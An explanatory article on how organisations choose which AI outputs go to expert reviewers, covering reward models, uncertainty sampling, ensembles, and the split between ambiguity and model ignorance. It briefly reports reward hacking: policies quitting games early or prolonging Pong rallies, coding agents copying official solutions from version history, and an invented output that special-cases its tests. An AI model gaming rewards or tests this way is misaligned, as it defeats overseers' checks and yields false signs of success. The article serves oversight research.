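# Selecting which model outputs to send for expert review

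## Expert review as a limited budget

Organisations that build AI systems rely on human experts to check their outputs. For example, a physician might mark an answer to a medical question as acceptable or not, or a lawyer might pick the better of two draft clauses. The systems produce far more text than the experts can read, so the organisations need a procedure for choosing which outputs to send them. Much of the theory behind this choice comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning, older than today's language models, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person will label.

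The *policy* is the model under review. The term comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward), and for a language model it means the probabilities of the different responses to a given prompt. A *reward model* is a separate model, trained on human judgements, that gives each output a numerical score, and developers then train the policy to earn high scores. A *judge* is a language model instructed to grade an output or compare two. A *label* is an expert's recorded verdict on an output or a pair of outputs.

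Reward models and judges can score everything the policy produces, but experts are much slower. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess model-written work on 30 legal tasks. The lawyers spent 242 hours on 3,069 judgements covering 2,274 outputs, a little under five minutes a judgement. Some worked pro bono, but at the hourly rates Yang and colleagues assume, the time was worth about $48,500, or $16 a judgement. Medical review can be slower still. For *ProMedical* (2026), a project to align medical language models, the panel of ten licensed physicians took about 30 minutes to compare two answers, including checking both against a detailed rubric. At that pace, one physician can make sixteen comparisons in an eight-hour day.

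The expert-annotated collections in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of language-model judges, each cover a few thousand outputs. A deployed system can produce that many in seconds. If a system gives 100,000 answers a day, and ten experts each read for six hours a day at five minutes an answer, they review 720 answers, less than one per cent of the day's output.

### What a reward model learns

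Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how, when designers specify rewards by hand, the system tends to find a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Earning high reward in ways the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Learning the reward from human judgements helps, but a learned reward also has flaws, and training pushes the policy to exploit them. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

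The judgements are mostly comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of an expert preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

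P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and differences of 1, 2 and 5 give 0.73, 0.88 and more than 0.99. Training makes the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser). If the reward model scores one answer 2 points higher and the expert agrees, that pair adds 0.13 to the total. If the expert prefers the other answer, the pair adds 2.13 and has a larger effect on the fit.

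Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method's comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. When each comparison pairs two answers to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would not contradict any label. So a score of 6 on a cookery question and 4 on a tax question do not by themselves show that the cookery answer is better. Because a single network scores both, the scales probably match to some extent, but the comparisons do not require them to. This matters for any procedure that ranks outputs from different prompts by reward.

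The basic formula also assumes that all experts share one scale of preference, but their judgments differ somewhat. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026), pairs of physicians independently decided whether a medical answer met a given criterion, and the two agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Some of a reward model's apparent error is therefore disagreement among the people whose judgments it was trained on.

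### Choosing from a pool

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) calls the usual setting pool-based active learning. A model trains on a small set of labelled examples, and a *selection rule* then scores every item in a large *pool* of unlabelled ones. The expert labels the highest-scoring items, which join the labelled set, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The items may be single outputs or, for a Bradley–Terry reward model, pairs of answers to one prompt. Research papers call the scoring formula an acquisition function. The simplest one measures how uncertain the model's prediction is.

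A pool, such as the previous day's answers in an overnight review, makes it possible to compare every item before choosing. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, contrast this with the stream-based setting, where items arrive one at a time and the system must decide immediately whether to ask for a label because it can't return to an item it skipped. A live chat service that holds back doubtful answers works this way.

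The model could retrain after every label, but experts take time to reply, so developers send items in *batches*. The experiments in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) use batches of 50 comparisons for this reason. But the scores do not change until the whole batch comes back, so if the pool holds fifty near-copies of one puzzling question, a naive rule may use all fifty labels on them.

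A selection rule is worth using only if it improves on *random selection*, which gives every output in the pool an equal chance of being chosen. Random selection needs no scores and almost no computation. It also produces a fair sample. If experts read 200 random outputs and reject 6, then about 3% of the whole pool is probably bad, whereas 6 rejections among the 200 most suspicious outputs give no such estimate. *Baseline Methods for Active Learning* (Cawley, 2011) found random selection "surprisingly effective" compared with more elaborate strategies, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reported the result in its title after testing selection rules on modern language models.

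Comparing a selection rule with random selection is fair only when both use the same budget. Most studies measure the budget in labels, which is reasonable when each label takes about the same time. But if a rule favours long or difficult outputs, experts may need more hours to label a hundred of its selections than a hundred random ones, and the label count would not show the difference.

### Three uses for an expert's hour

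Which selection rule is better depends on what the labels are for. They can improve a model, stop a bad output before it does harm, or reveal a kind of failure that nobody has named yet. One ranking generally can't serve all three purposes, though people often talk as if it could.

When expert labels are used to train a model, how much the model improves on outputs that no expert will read matters far more than any single output. Researchers measure this improvement with a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labels. In an example from Settles, a classifier learns to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Its accuracy was 0.810 after 30 labels on the posts where it was least certain, compared with 0.730 after 30 labels on random posts. Selecting posts by uncertainty remained more accurate than random selection throughout the first hundred labels.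 The result is clear, but the task is easier than judging a legal memo because it has only two categories and an undisputed right answer for each post.

An assistant can mislead customers long before anyone retrains it, so one purpose of expert review is to catch individual bad outputs. A natural measure of success is harm averted per hour of expert time. An hour spent preventing one error with 200 units of harm is worth more than an hour spent correcting ten errors with 1 unit each. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of wrong answers that no reviewer reads. Its test set had 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and its budget allowed 144 reviews. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Even a perfect detector would have left 60%, because 144 reviews cannot cover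 360 errors. Ranking by estimated risk left 60.5%, so better detection could have lowered the share by only half a percentage point.

Prioritizing errors that a reviewer could fix helped considerably. Park and colleagues also counted an error as removed only if the source material allowed a definite correction. By this measure, the risk ranking left 88% of the errors in place, compared with 91% for random selection. A ranking that also considered how repairable and serious each error was likely to be left 72%. The errors were artificial, and the researchers assigned repairability by type of error without timing any human reviewer, so the gap may be quite different in a real queue. But the distinction between finding an error and preventing its harm seems right, and learning curves don't measure it.

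**Discovering new kinds of failure.** The third use applies when no one knows what to look for. Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, give the example of an astronomer with a large sky survey. Known theory explains 99.9% of the objects. Of the rest, 99% are strange for dull reasons, such as a satellite crossing the picture, and only the remaining 1% are worth telescope time. One example of a new category is usually enough for an expert to recognise others, so Pelleg and Moore measure how many items the expert must label before seeing at least one member of each category. In one survey of 1.4 million objects, their method reached the smallest category, which had 24 members, after about 250 labels. Random selection would need about 58,000 on average.

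Their results also show that a selection rule can work well for one use and badly for another. Choosing the most ambiguous items did well on baseball and hockey, but on their simulated data it found new categories more slowly than random selection did. The reason is that ambiguous items lie between categories the model already has, and members of an unknown category rarely lie there.

Language models have the same problem with unnamed failures. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) examines coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer to complete a task. Some agents had found the official solution to a programming problem in the project's version history and copied it. A language-model judge shown one of these look-ups rated it as routine, and flagged the cheating only after receiving a report that described the exploit. A person reading randomly selected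 actions would reach the first confirmed case of copying at the 29th action on average, compared with the 3rd when a ranking by unusual behaviour set the reading order.

The uses also call for different kinds of label. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.73 minutes to score one against a rubric, or about 31 comparisons or 13 scores an hour. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often (67% of the time against 54%), though part of that advantage was associated with the better outputs being longer. Comparisons therefore seem better for training a reward model, but they are poorly suited to catching bad outputs, because a reviewer comparing two dangerous answers still marks one as better.

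### Six invented outputs

A small pool makes the differences between selection rules easier to see. The outputs and all the numbers below are invented.

| Output | Probability acceptable, four models | Reward | Novelty distance | Cost if wrong | Samples that agree, of ten | Judges' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Routine correct answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3–0 |
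| B. Joke on which people differ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 2–1 |
| C. Answer to an unfamiliar drug question | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 5 | 0.4 | 20 | 6 | 2–1 |
| D. Faulty code that special-cases its tests | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 9 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 3–0 |
| E. Answer in a rare format | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 8 | 3–0 |
| F. Payment instruction | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 6 | 0.3 | 200 | 9 | 3–0 |

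The probabilities come from an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task. Here, four models each estimate the chance that an expert would accept the output. The reward is a reward model's score, assumed to be comparable across prompts, although a Bradley–Terry fit alone does not guarantee this. Novelty distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the output is from outputs already seen. Cost if wrong is in arbitrary units. The next column shows how many of the policy's ten answers to the same prompt agree with the one under review. The last column gives three judges' votes, with votes to accept first.

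D's code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results without solving the problem, so it passes every test and fails on anything else. Yet it has the highest reward in the pool, the highest probabilities and a unanimous vote in its favour. A bad output that the scoring models rate as good with little doubt is a *confident error*. F is very likely fine, and labelling it would probably do little to improve the models, but a mistake in it would do at least ten times as much harm as a mistake in any other output.

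Suppose the expert has time to read two of the six outputs. Random selection gives each output a one-in-three chance of being read, so D goes unread two times out of three. If the expert reads all six in random order, D comes up at position 3.5 on average, so a rule that places D fourth or lower does worse than random ordering.

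## Uncertainty and disagreement within an ensemble

The most widely used selection rules send experts the outputs whose labels are hardest to predict. Some rules measure this difficulty from one model's probabilities, and others from the spread of predictions across several models. The same output can be highly uncertain by one measure and not at all uncertain by the other.

### Doubt in one model's probabilities

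Lewis and Gale (1994) named the simplest rule *uncertainty sampling* in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Their classifier estimated the probability that a news story belonged to a category, and a person then labelled the stories with probabilities nearest 0.5.

When there are more than two possible labels, "nearest 0.5" no longer works and developers use one of three scores:

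- *Least confidence* is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. The rule picks the highest score.
- *Margin* is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the runner-up. The rule picks the smallest margin. Ko (2016), in *Active Learning*, credits it to a 2001 paper by Scheffer and colleagues.
- *Entropy* takes every label into account: H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where the sum runs over the labels y. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

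Margin, least confidence and entropy rank outputs in the same order when there are two labels, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose reviewers grade answers as acceptable, slightly faulty or seriously faulty, and the model gives one answer probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The first answer is more uncertain by margin (0.01 against 0.10), but the second is more uncertain by least confidence (0.60 against 0.50) and entropy (1.57 bits against 1.07). Margin seems the better choice if the aim is to distinguish more accurately between two labels, and entropy if any of the labels could matter.

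For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the pair of answers with the smallest difference in reward is the most uncertain by all three scores. Equal rewards give 1 bit of entropy, a difference of 2 gives 0.53 bits, and a difference of 5 gives 0.06 bits.

Lewis and Gale tested the rule on titles from the Associated Press newswire, using ten categories such as stories about Burma or about savings bonds. They started each classifier with three examples of its category, then ran 249 rounds in which it selected four titles for labelling, for a total of 999 labels per category. For most categories, the resulting classifier did about as well as one trained on all 319,463 titles, or better. Random selection sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

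That is probably the most favorable result in the literature, and two features of the test help to explain it. The categories were rare, covering between 0.07% and 0.5% of titles, so a thousand random titles would contain only about one to five examples of each. Pairs of answers have no such rare label, because each position wins about half the time if the order is random. The classifier also made poor use of large training sets, and a better one would have narrowed the gap. In six of the ten categories, Lewis and Gale's classifier did better with 999 chosen titles than with the full collection, and they suspected that their method of choosing which words to use was the cause.

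They also warned that a single classifier underestimates its true uncertainty. Many parameter settings can fit the same labels, and training returns only one. If the others would have given different predictions for a new output, the single model's probability does not reflect that disagreement.

### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed training several models on the same labels and requesting labels for inputs on which the models disagree. In their theory, the committee is drawn at random from the *version space*, the set of all parameter settings that agree with every label so far. The rule selects an input that half of the committee labels positive and half negative. Either answer eliminates roughly half of the version space, so it yields close to 1 bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

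Seung and colleagues illustrated this with a guessing game. A teacher picks a secret number between 0 and 1 and answers "higher" or "lower" to each guess. If every guess halves the remaining interval, ten guesses shrink it to a length of 1/1,024. Ten random guesses leave an interval of about 1/6 on average, because most of them fall outside the remaining interval and add no information. In general, the error falls exponentially with the number of well-chosen questions, but only in inverse proportion to the number of random ones.

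The second test used a perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs. With few examples per weight, a committee of two learned only slightly faster than with random selection. The exponential improvement came later, as examples accumulated. Freund, Seung and colleagues (*Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, 1992) extended the result to a broader class of problems. They proved that a two-member committee's error falls exponentially with the number of questions, as long as the information gained per question stays above a fixed minimum.

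These results assume that the labels contain no mistakes, that some setting of the model fits them perfectly, and that one can sample at random from the version space. Lewis and Gale considered all three assumptions problematic for real tasks. Expert review violates the first, since physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues agreed on only about three-quarters of items. In the guessing game, one wrong reply permanently excludes the hidden number. A practical system has to treat each label as evidence instead of proof, so it learns less from each one.

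Committees usually return probabilities, and counting votes throws some of that information away. Two models at 0.49 and 0.51 split the vote just as evenly as two at 0.1 and 0.9. *Ensemble variance* keeps the distinction. For K models with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄, it is

variance = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

The variance is 0.0001 for the first pair of models and 0.16 for the second.

### Scores for the six invented outputs

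The table applies entropy and variance to the invented pool. The entropy comes from the average of the four models' probabilities.

| Output | Average probability acceptable | Entropy (bits) | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Routine correct answer | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B. Joke on which people differ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C. Answer to an unfamiliar drug question | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| D. Faulty code that special-cases its tests | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 |
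| E. Answer in a rare format | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 |
| F. Payment instruction | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |

Entropy does not distinguish B from C, so an expert with time for two outputs reads both. But a label for C, the drug question, is much more useful than one for B, the joke. All four models agree that the joke will divide people, so one more person's opinion of it would change little. The models contradict each other on the drug question, and a label would show which of them to trust. Variance selects only C because it reflects what the models don't know, not disagreement among reviewers.

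D looks safe under both rules. Entropy ranks it last, and variance ties it at zero with four other outputs. If the tie is broken at random, D has a one in five chance of getting the second review place, compared with one in three if both places were filled at random. Adding models helps only if at least one of them rates the code differently, and models trained on the same labels may well make the same mistake.

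### Choosing clips of robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought ensemble variance to reward models. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. People watched short clips of the policy's behaviour and said which was better, and a reward model learned from their choices. The procedure ran as a loop:

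1. The policy acts in the game or simulator and produces new behaviour.
2. The system draws pairs of clips from this recent behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long. It draws ten times as many pairs as people will see.
3. Three reward predictors each estimate which clip in a pair a person would prefer.
4. The pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions go to a person, who picks a clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
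5. The predictors train on the growing set of comparisons, and the policy trains on the average of their rewards.

Suppose three predictors give the first clip in pair A probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all give the first clip in pair B a probability of 0.5. Both pairs average 0.5, but the variance is 0.06 for pair A and 0 for pair B, so the person sees pair A. The predictors differ partly because each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons repeat and others are left out.

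The contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and each experiment with real people took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched training on the true reward across the robot tasks. This was an important result for learning from human feedback, but it does not show that the selection rule helped, because averaging over the ensemble also cancels some of its members' errors. That could improve the rewards even if the rule chose poor comparisons.

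To test selection by ensemble variance, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection and left the rest of the method unchanged. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and they averaged results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. They called ensemble variance a "crude approximation" and reported that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Ideally, they wrote, the system would choose comparisons by the expected value of the information each would provide, but they left that to future work.

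I would not read much into the result on any single task, because three to five runs leave plenty of room for chance. More importantly, the rule failed to help reliably even though the program's labels followed the true reward exactly.

The timing of the labels had a clearer effect. When the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the table-tennis game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Labels on the policy's latest behaviour expose this kind of failure even if the system picks the clips at random.

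### Estimating uncertainty in large reward models

The robot reward predictors were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so training three of them took little computation. A reward model built on a language model can have billions of parameters. Developers therefore tend to train several copies of a small part of it, or train it once and calculate how much its parameters could change while still fitting the labels.

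One common method freezes the language model and trains several small networks, or *heads*, on top. The frozen model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and each head turns the embedding into a reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, uses 20 heads, with the average of their rewards as the final reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

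The standard deviation of an answer's reward across heads can mislead as a measure of disagreement, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose one head gives two answers rewards of 5 and 3, and another gives them 15 and 13. Both heads give a 0.88 probability that an expert prefers the first answer, yet the standard deviation of each answer's reward is about 7. *RewardUQ* handles this by adding a training penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. Measuring the variance of the predicted preferences, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

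The *Laplace approximation* needs only one trained model. It finds the best-fitting parameters and then places a bell curve around them, narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit and wide where it would make little difference. Developers often apply it only to the last layer, because the calculation needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. If that layer multiplies the embedding z by a list of weights, the uncertainty of an answer's reward is

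u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H measures how much the labelled pairs constrain each direction of the embedding. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests, H is the sum of (z₁ − z₂)(z₁ − z₂)ᵀ over all labelled pairs, plus a small constant on the diagonal, where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two answers.

For example, suppose an embedding has only two features, 99 labelled pairs differ by one unit in the first feature alone, three differ by one unit in the second alone, and the constant is 1. The diagonal entries of H are then 100 and 4. An answer with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1/√4 = 0.5, so the rule favours the second. This calculation does not use the experts' verdicts. With a frozen language model, this version therefore measures how well the labelled pairs cover a region, not how well the reward model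 predicts there.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that updates the uncertainty after every label. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter tracks the reward model's parameters, treating each expert comparison as a measurement. A surprising label moves the estimate, and every label narrows the uncertainty in the parameter directions it bears on.

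Tracking every parameter would require too large a matrix, with 25 million entries for a network of 5,000 parameters. Zhou and Biyik therefore train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, record how its parameters move, and extract the 200 main directions of movement. The filter works only within those directions, which cuts the matrix to 40,000 entries. To score a new pair, the system draws 100 sets of parameters from the current estimate and treats them as an ensemble.

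### How good the estimates are

*RewardUQ* compares heads on a frozen model and a last-layer Laplace approximation with two methods that adjust more of the language model. One trains eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights. The other, dropout, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the reward changes. The researchers trained each kind of model on up to three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparison pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

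In this ranking, methods score higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the likely ranges for the two answers' rewards do not overlap. The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but separate heads beat it on one of the three training datasets.

The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Some models started from Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model, and others from a version already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Separate heads and the Laplace approximation did much better with the preference-trained version, which makes sense because they cannot change the embeddings they receive. With the general-purpose model, adapters and dropout did better. An organisation with a fixed labelling budget may therefore gain more from a better starting model than from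 a more elaborate uncertainty formula.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, their confident mistakes fell more slowly than their confident correct predictions rose. This is a problem for finding outputs like D, because an uncertainty rule doesn't send confident mistakes for review.

The probabilities were fairly well *calibrated*. In a calibrated model, answers with a predicted 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. In the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examined most closely, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was below ten percentage points for every method. But calibration is an average over many pairs, so it does not guarantee that the most uncertain pairs are the ones most worth labelling. *RewardUQ* did not test whether they are, since none of its experiments used the uncertainty estimates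 to choose which pairs to label. Gleave and Irving tried this in 2022 with an ensemble of language reward models and found no gain over random selection.

### Selection with the newer estimates

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose pairs of answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers. The system draws one plausible set of rewards from the approximation's bell curve and takes the answer that scores highest. It then picks a second answer, favouring either another strong one or the one for which the predicted result of the comparison has the highest variance. It can also mix these two criteria.

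The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model providing labels in place of a human annotator. With 1,400 labels and three runs, the best mixture of variance and strength predicted 59.7% of unseen comparisons correctly, compared with 56.1% when the system chose pairs at random. Choosing the rival by variance alone gave 59.6%, and by strength alone 59.3%. The differences between these three ways of choosing the rival are far too small to show which is best.

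With 3,500 labels the lead grew to 63.5% against 54.9%, but this came from a single run, and the best setting left out the variance term. Choosing rivals by variance alone gave 58.7% accuracy. Random selection scored lower than it had with 1,400 labels, which suggests that chance variation between runs is not much smaller than some of the reported gains. The results favour choosing pairs with some care, but give little support to choosing them for maximum variance.

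Cercola and colleagues also tested the method on finding the minimum of a mathematical function from comparisons alone. In two dimensions its final error was 44% lower than that of an established method. Both methods chose their own comparisons, so the test does not show how either would fare against random selection.

Zhou and Biyik tested each method with chosen pairs and again with random ones, and measured how quickly its predictions of unseen labels improved. They used 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes, with 60 comparisons for each task from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program supplied the labels and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong.

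| Method | Average gain from choosing pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The gain is in units of the normalised area under the learning curve, and the p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if choosing pairs made no difference. The ordinary ensemble benefited most from choosing its pairs, while PreferenceEKF barely benefited. When both used chosen pairs, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so it would have stayed about 0.04 ahead even if it alone had used random pairs. In these tests, improving how the model learned from labels helped more than improving how the labels were chosen.

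The selection score also mattered. The figures in the table come from *information gain*, which discounts uncertainty that no further label could remove. When Zhou and Biyik used ensemble disagreement or entropy instead, PreferenceEKF did no better with chosen pairs than with random ones. Policies trained on the finished reward models performed similarly across all the methods that used chosen pairs, despite the differences in prediction.

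PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes for a run that took the Laplace approximation nearly six hours. But its reward models were small networks, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of modern language models. None of the methods they tested predicted crowd workers' labels well. The workers had different preferences, while PreferenceEKF's single bell curve suits one person's preferences. A panel of experts who disagree would pose the same difficulty.

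## Genuine ambiguity and model ignorance

The joke (B) in the invented pool is an example of *genuine ambiguity*, uncertainty that more labels cannot remove because competent reviewers differ. The drug question (C) is an example of *model ignorance*, which more labels would remove. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare an ensemble to a group of doctors. Averaging the doctors' opinions hides whether they all found a case too unclear to diagnose or each gave a confident diagnosis that contradicted the others.

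If the labels will train a model, an expert's time seems better spent on outputs that reflect the model's ignorance than on ambiguous cases, because a label can reduce ignorance. The distinction matters much less for catching bad outputs. A medical answer that half of all physicians would reject needs attention before a patient reads it, even if labeling it wouldn't improve the model.

### Splitting the entropy

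An ensemble gives a way to estimate the two parts separately. For K models with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(p_k) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The sum is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions and represents ambiguity. The remainder, I, is the *mutual information* between the label and the identity of the correct model, and represents ignorance.

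For the joke, every model predicts 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the total of 1 bit is all ambiguity and I is 0. For the drug question, each model predicts either 0.1 or 0.9 and has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The total is again 1 bit, so I is 0.53 bits.

The same 0.53 is also the number of bits by which an expert's label would reduce uncertainty about which models are right. Suppose that either the two models at 0.9 or the two at 0.1 are right, with equal probability. If the expert accepts the drug answer, the probability that the 0.9 models are right rises from 50% to 90%. If the expert rejects it, the probability falls to 10%. Either way, the uncertainty drops from 1 bit to 0.47.

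Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this equivalence to build BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), a rule that sends experts the items with the highest mutual information. Calculating directly how much the model would learn from each label requires updating it once for every possible label of every item, or 200,000 times for 100,000 pairs with two possible labels each. The entropy formula needs only the current models' predictions. Houlsby and colleagues also extended the rule to comparisons between two items, the form of label that most reward models use.

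Ranking by total entropy has a known fault: it can keep selecting items from regions where the labels are noisy. BALD avoids this by ranking items by mutual information. Ensemble variance also avoids it and usually picks similar items, but BALD gives more weight to disagreement between probabilities near 0 or 1. If two models predict 0.01 and 0.11, the variance is the same as if they predict 0.45 and 0.55, but the mutual information is about five times as large.

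### The argument for labelling where the model is ignorant

The case for BALD and similar rules rests on four claims:

1. More labels would remove one part of a prediction's uncertainty and leave the other.
2. Ensemble members disagree where the removable part is large.
3. Removing it makes the model better at its task.
4. A label on a genuinely ambiguous output is worth little.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) presents the conclusion as a conjecture and tests selection by ignorance alone. Its measure depends on whether, for each label, there is a model that both fits the data well and clearly favours that label. Ignorance is high if such models exist for both labels, and ambiguity is high if they exist for neither. The measure doesn't use an ensemble.

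The measure takes into account the amount of evidence behind a prediction. Suppose the labelled examples most similar to a new item split evenly between the two labels. With one example of each label, the formula gives an ignorance of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignorance falls to 0.33 with ten of each and 0.18 with fifty of each, while ambiguity rises from 0.38 to 0.82. A classifier that used only the proportion of each label would predict 50% in all three cases.

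Nguyen and colleagues compared selection methods on eight small datasets, of 197 to 1,372 items, on subjects such as breast cancer and forged banknotes. With a classifier that predicts from nearby examples, choosing items by ignorance gave the highest accuracy and choosing by ambiguity gave the lowest. Ordinary uncertainty sampling and random selection fell in between. Decision trees gave much the same result. The gains from choosing by ignorance over ordinary uncertainty sampling were modest but fairly consistent.

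With logistic regression, however, selection by ignorance did about as well as ordinary uncertainty sampling. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that because the model assumes a linear relationship, a few labels remove most of its ignorance. This result is the closest to reward modelling, because a Bradley–Terry model with one linear layer on a frozen language model is a logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. But an embedding can have thousands of features, and these datasets had at most 41, so a reward model's ignorance might last much longer.

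### Removable by what?

Whether labels can remove an uncertainty depends on what else stays fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance, although someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. Heiss and colleagues give the more practical example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month. If the model uses only price and size, much of the outcome appears random, and adding the location removes much of that randomness. Uncertainty about the joke may also shrink if the model is given information about the reader.

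The choice of model matters as well. If a reward model is too simple to represent what experts care about, more labels won't fix that, but a larger model might. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that existing definitions disagree on whether this error counts as ambiguity or ignorance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence of the distinction, which is that it always depends on a stated set-up, including what may change. That seems right, but it means that an output is ambiguous only relative to the information available, the model used and the instructions given to reviewers.

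*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, can contradict its usual measure, mutual information. Suppose one of two dosing rules is correct, and they give the same dose for adults but different doses for children. No number of expert labels on adult questions can show which rule is correct, but a single label on a child's dose can. The mutual information for the child's question is 1 bit, so the measure counts the uncertainty as ignorance, but if the usual data covers only adults, collecting more of it won't reduce that uncertainty.

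Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only different data would. A selection rule can pick out the informative question for labelling only if the pool contains a question about children. If it doesn't, a high uncertainty score won't show that the organisation needs to look outside the pool.

### When ensemble members agree too much

Young also tested whether ensembles detect ignorance, using a problem that closely matches the drug question. The true probability was either 0.1 or 0.9, and the training data didn't indicate which, so the correct mutual information was 0.53 bits throughout. An ensemble of eight small neural networks estimated it at 0.33 bits early in training, but at only 0.0005 bits by the end.

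The networks had all learned to predict about 0.5, which minimises the expected loss for a model that can't distinguish the cases. In the invented pool, that would turn the drug question's predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 into four predictions of 0.5, the same as for the joke. BALD would then score the two equally.

This result applies to models trained across many related problems, such as those that infer the current problem from examples in a prompt. The members of an ensemble trained once on a single dataset usually still disagree somewhat. Young shows that in a linear model with more weights than examples, the amount of disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance, regardless of what the model has learned.

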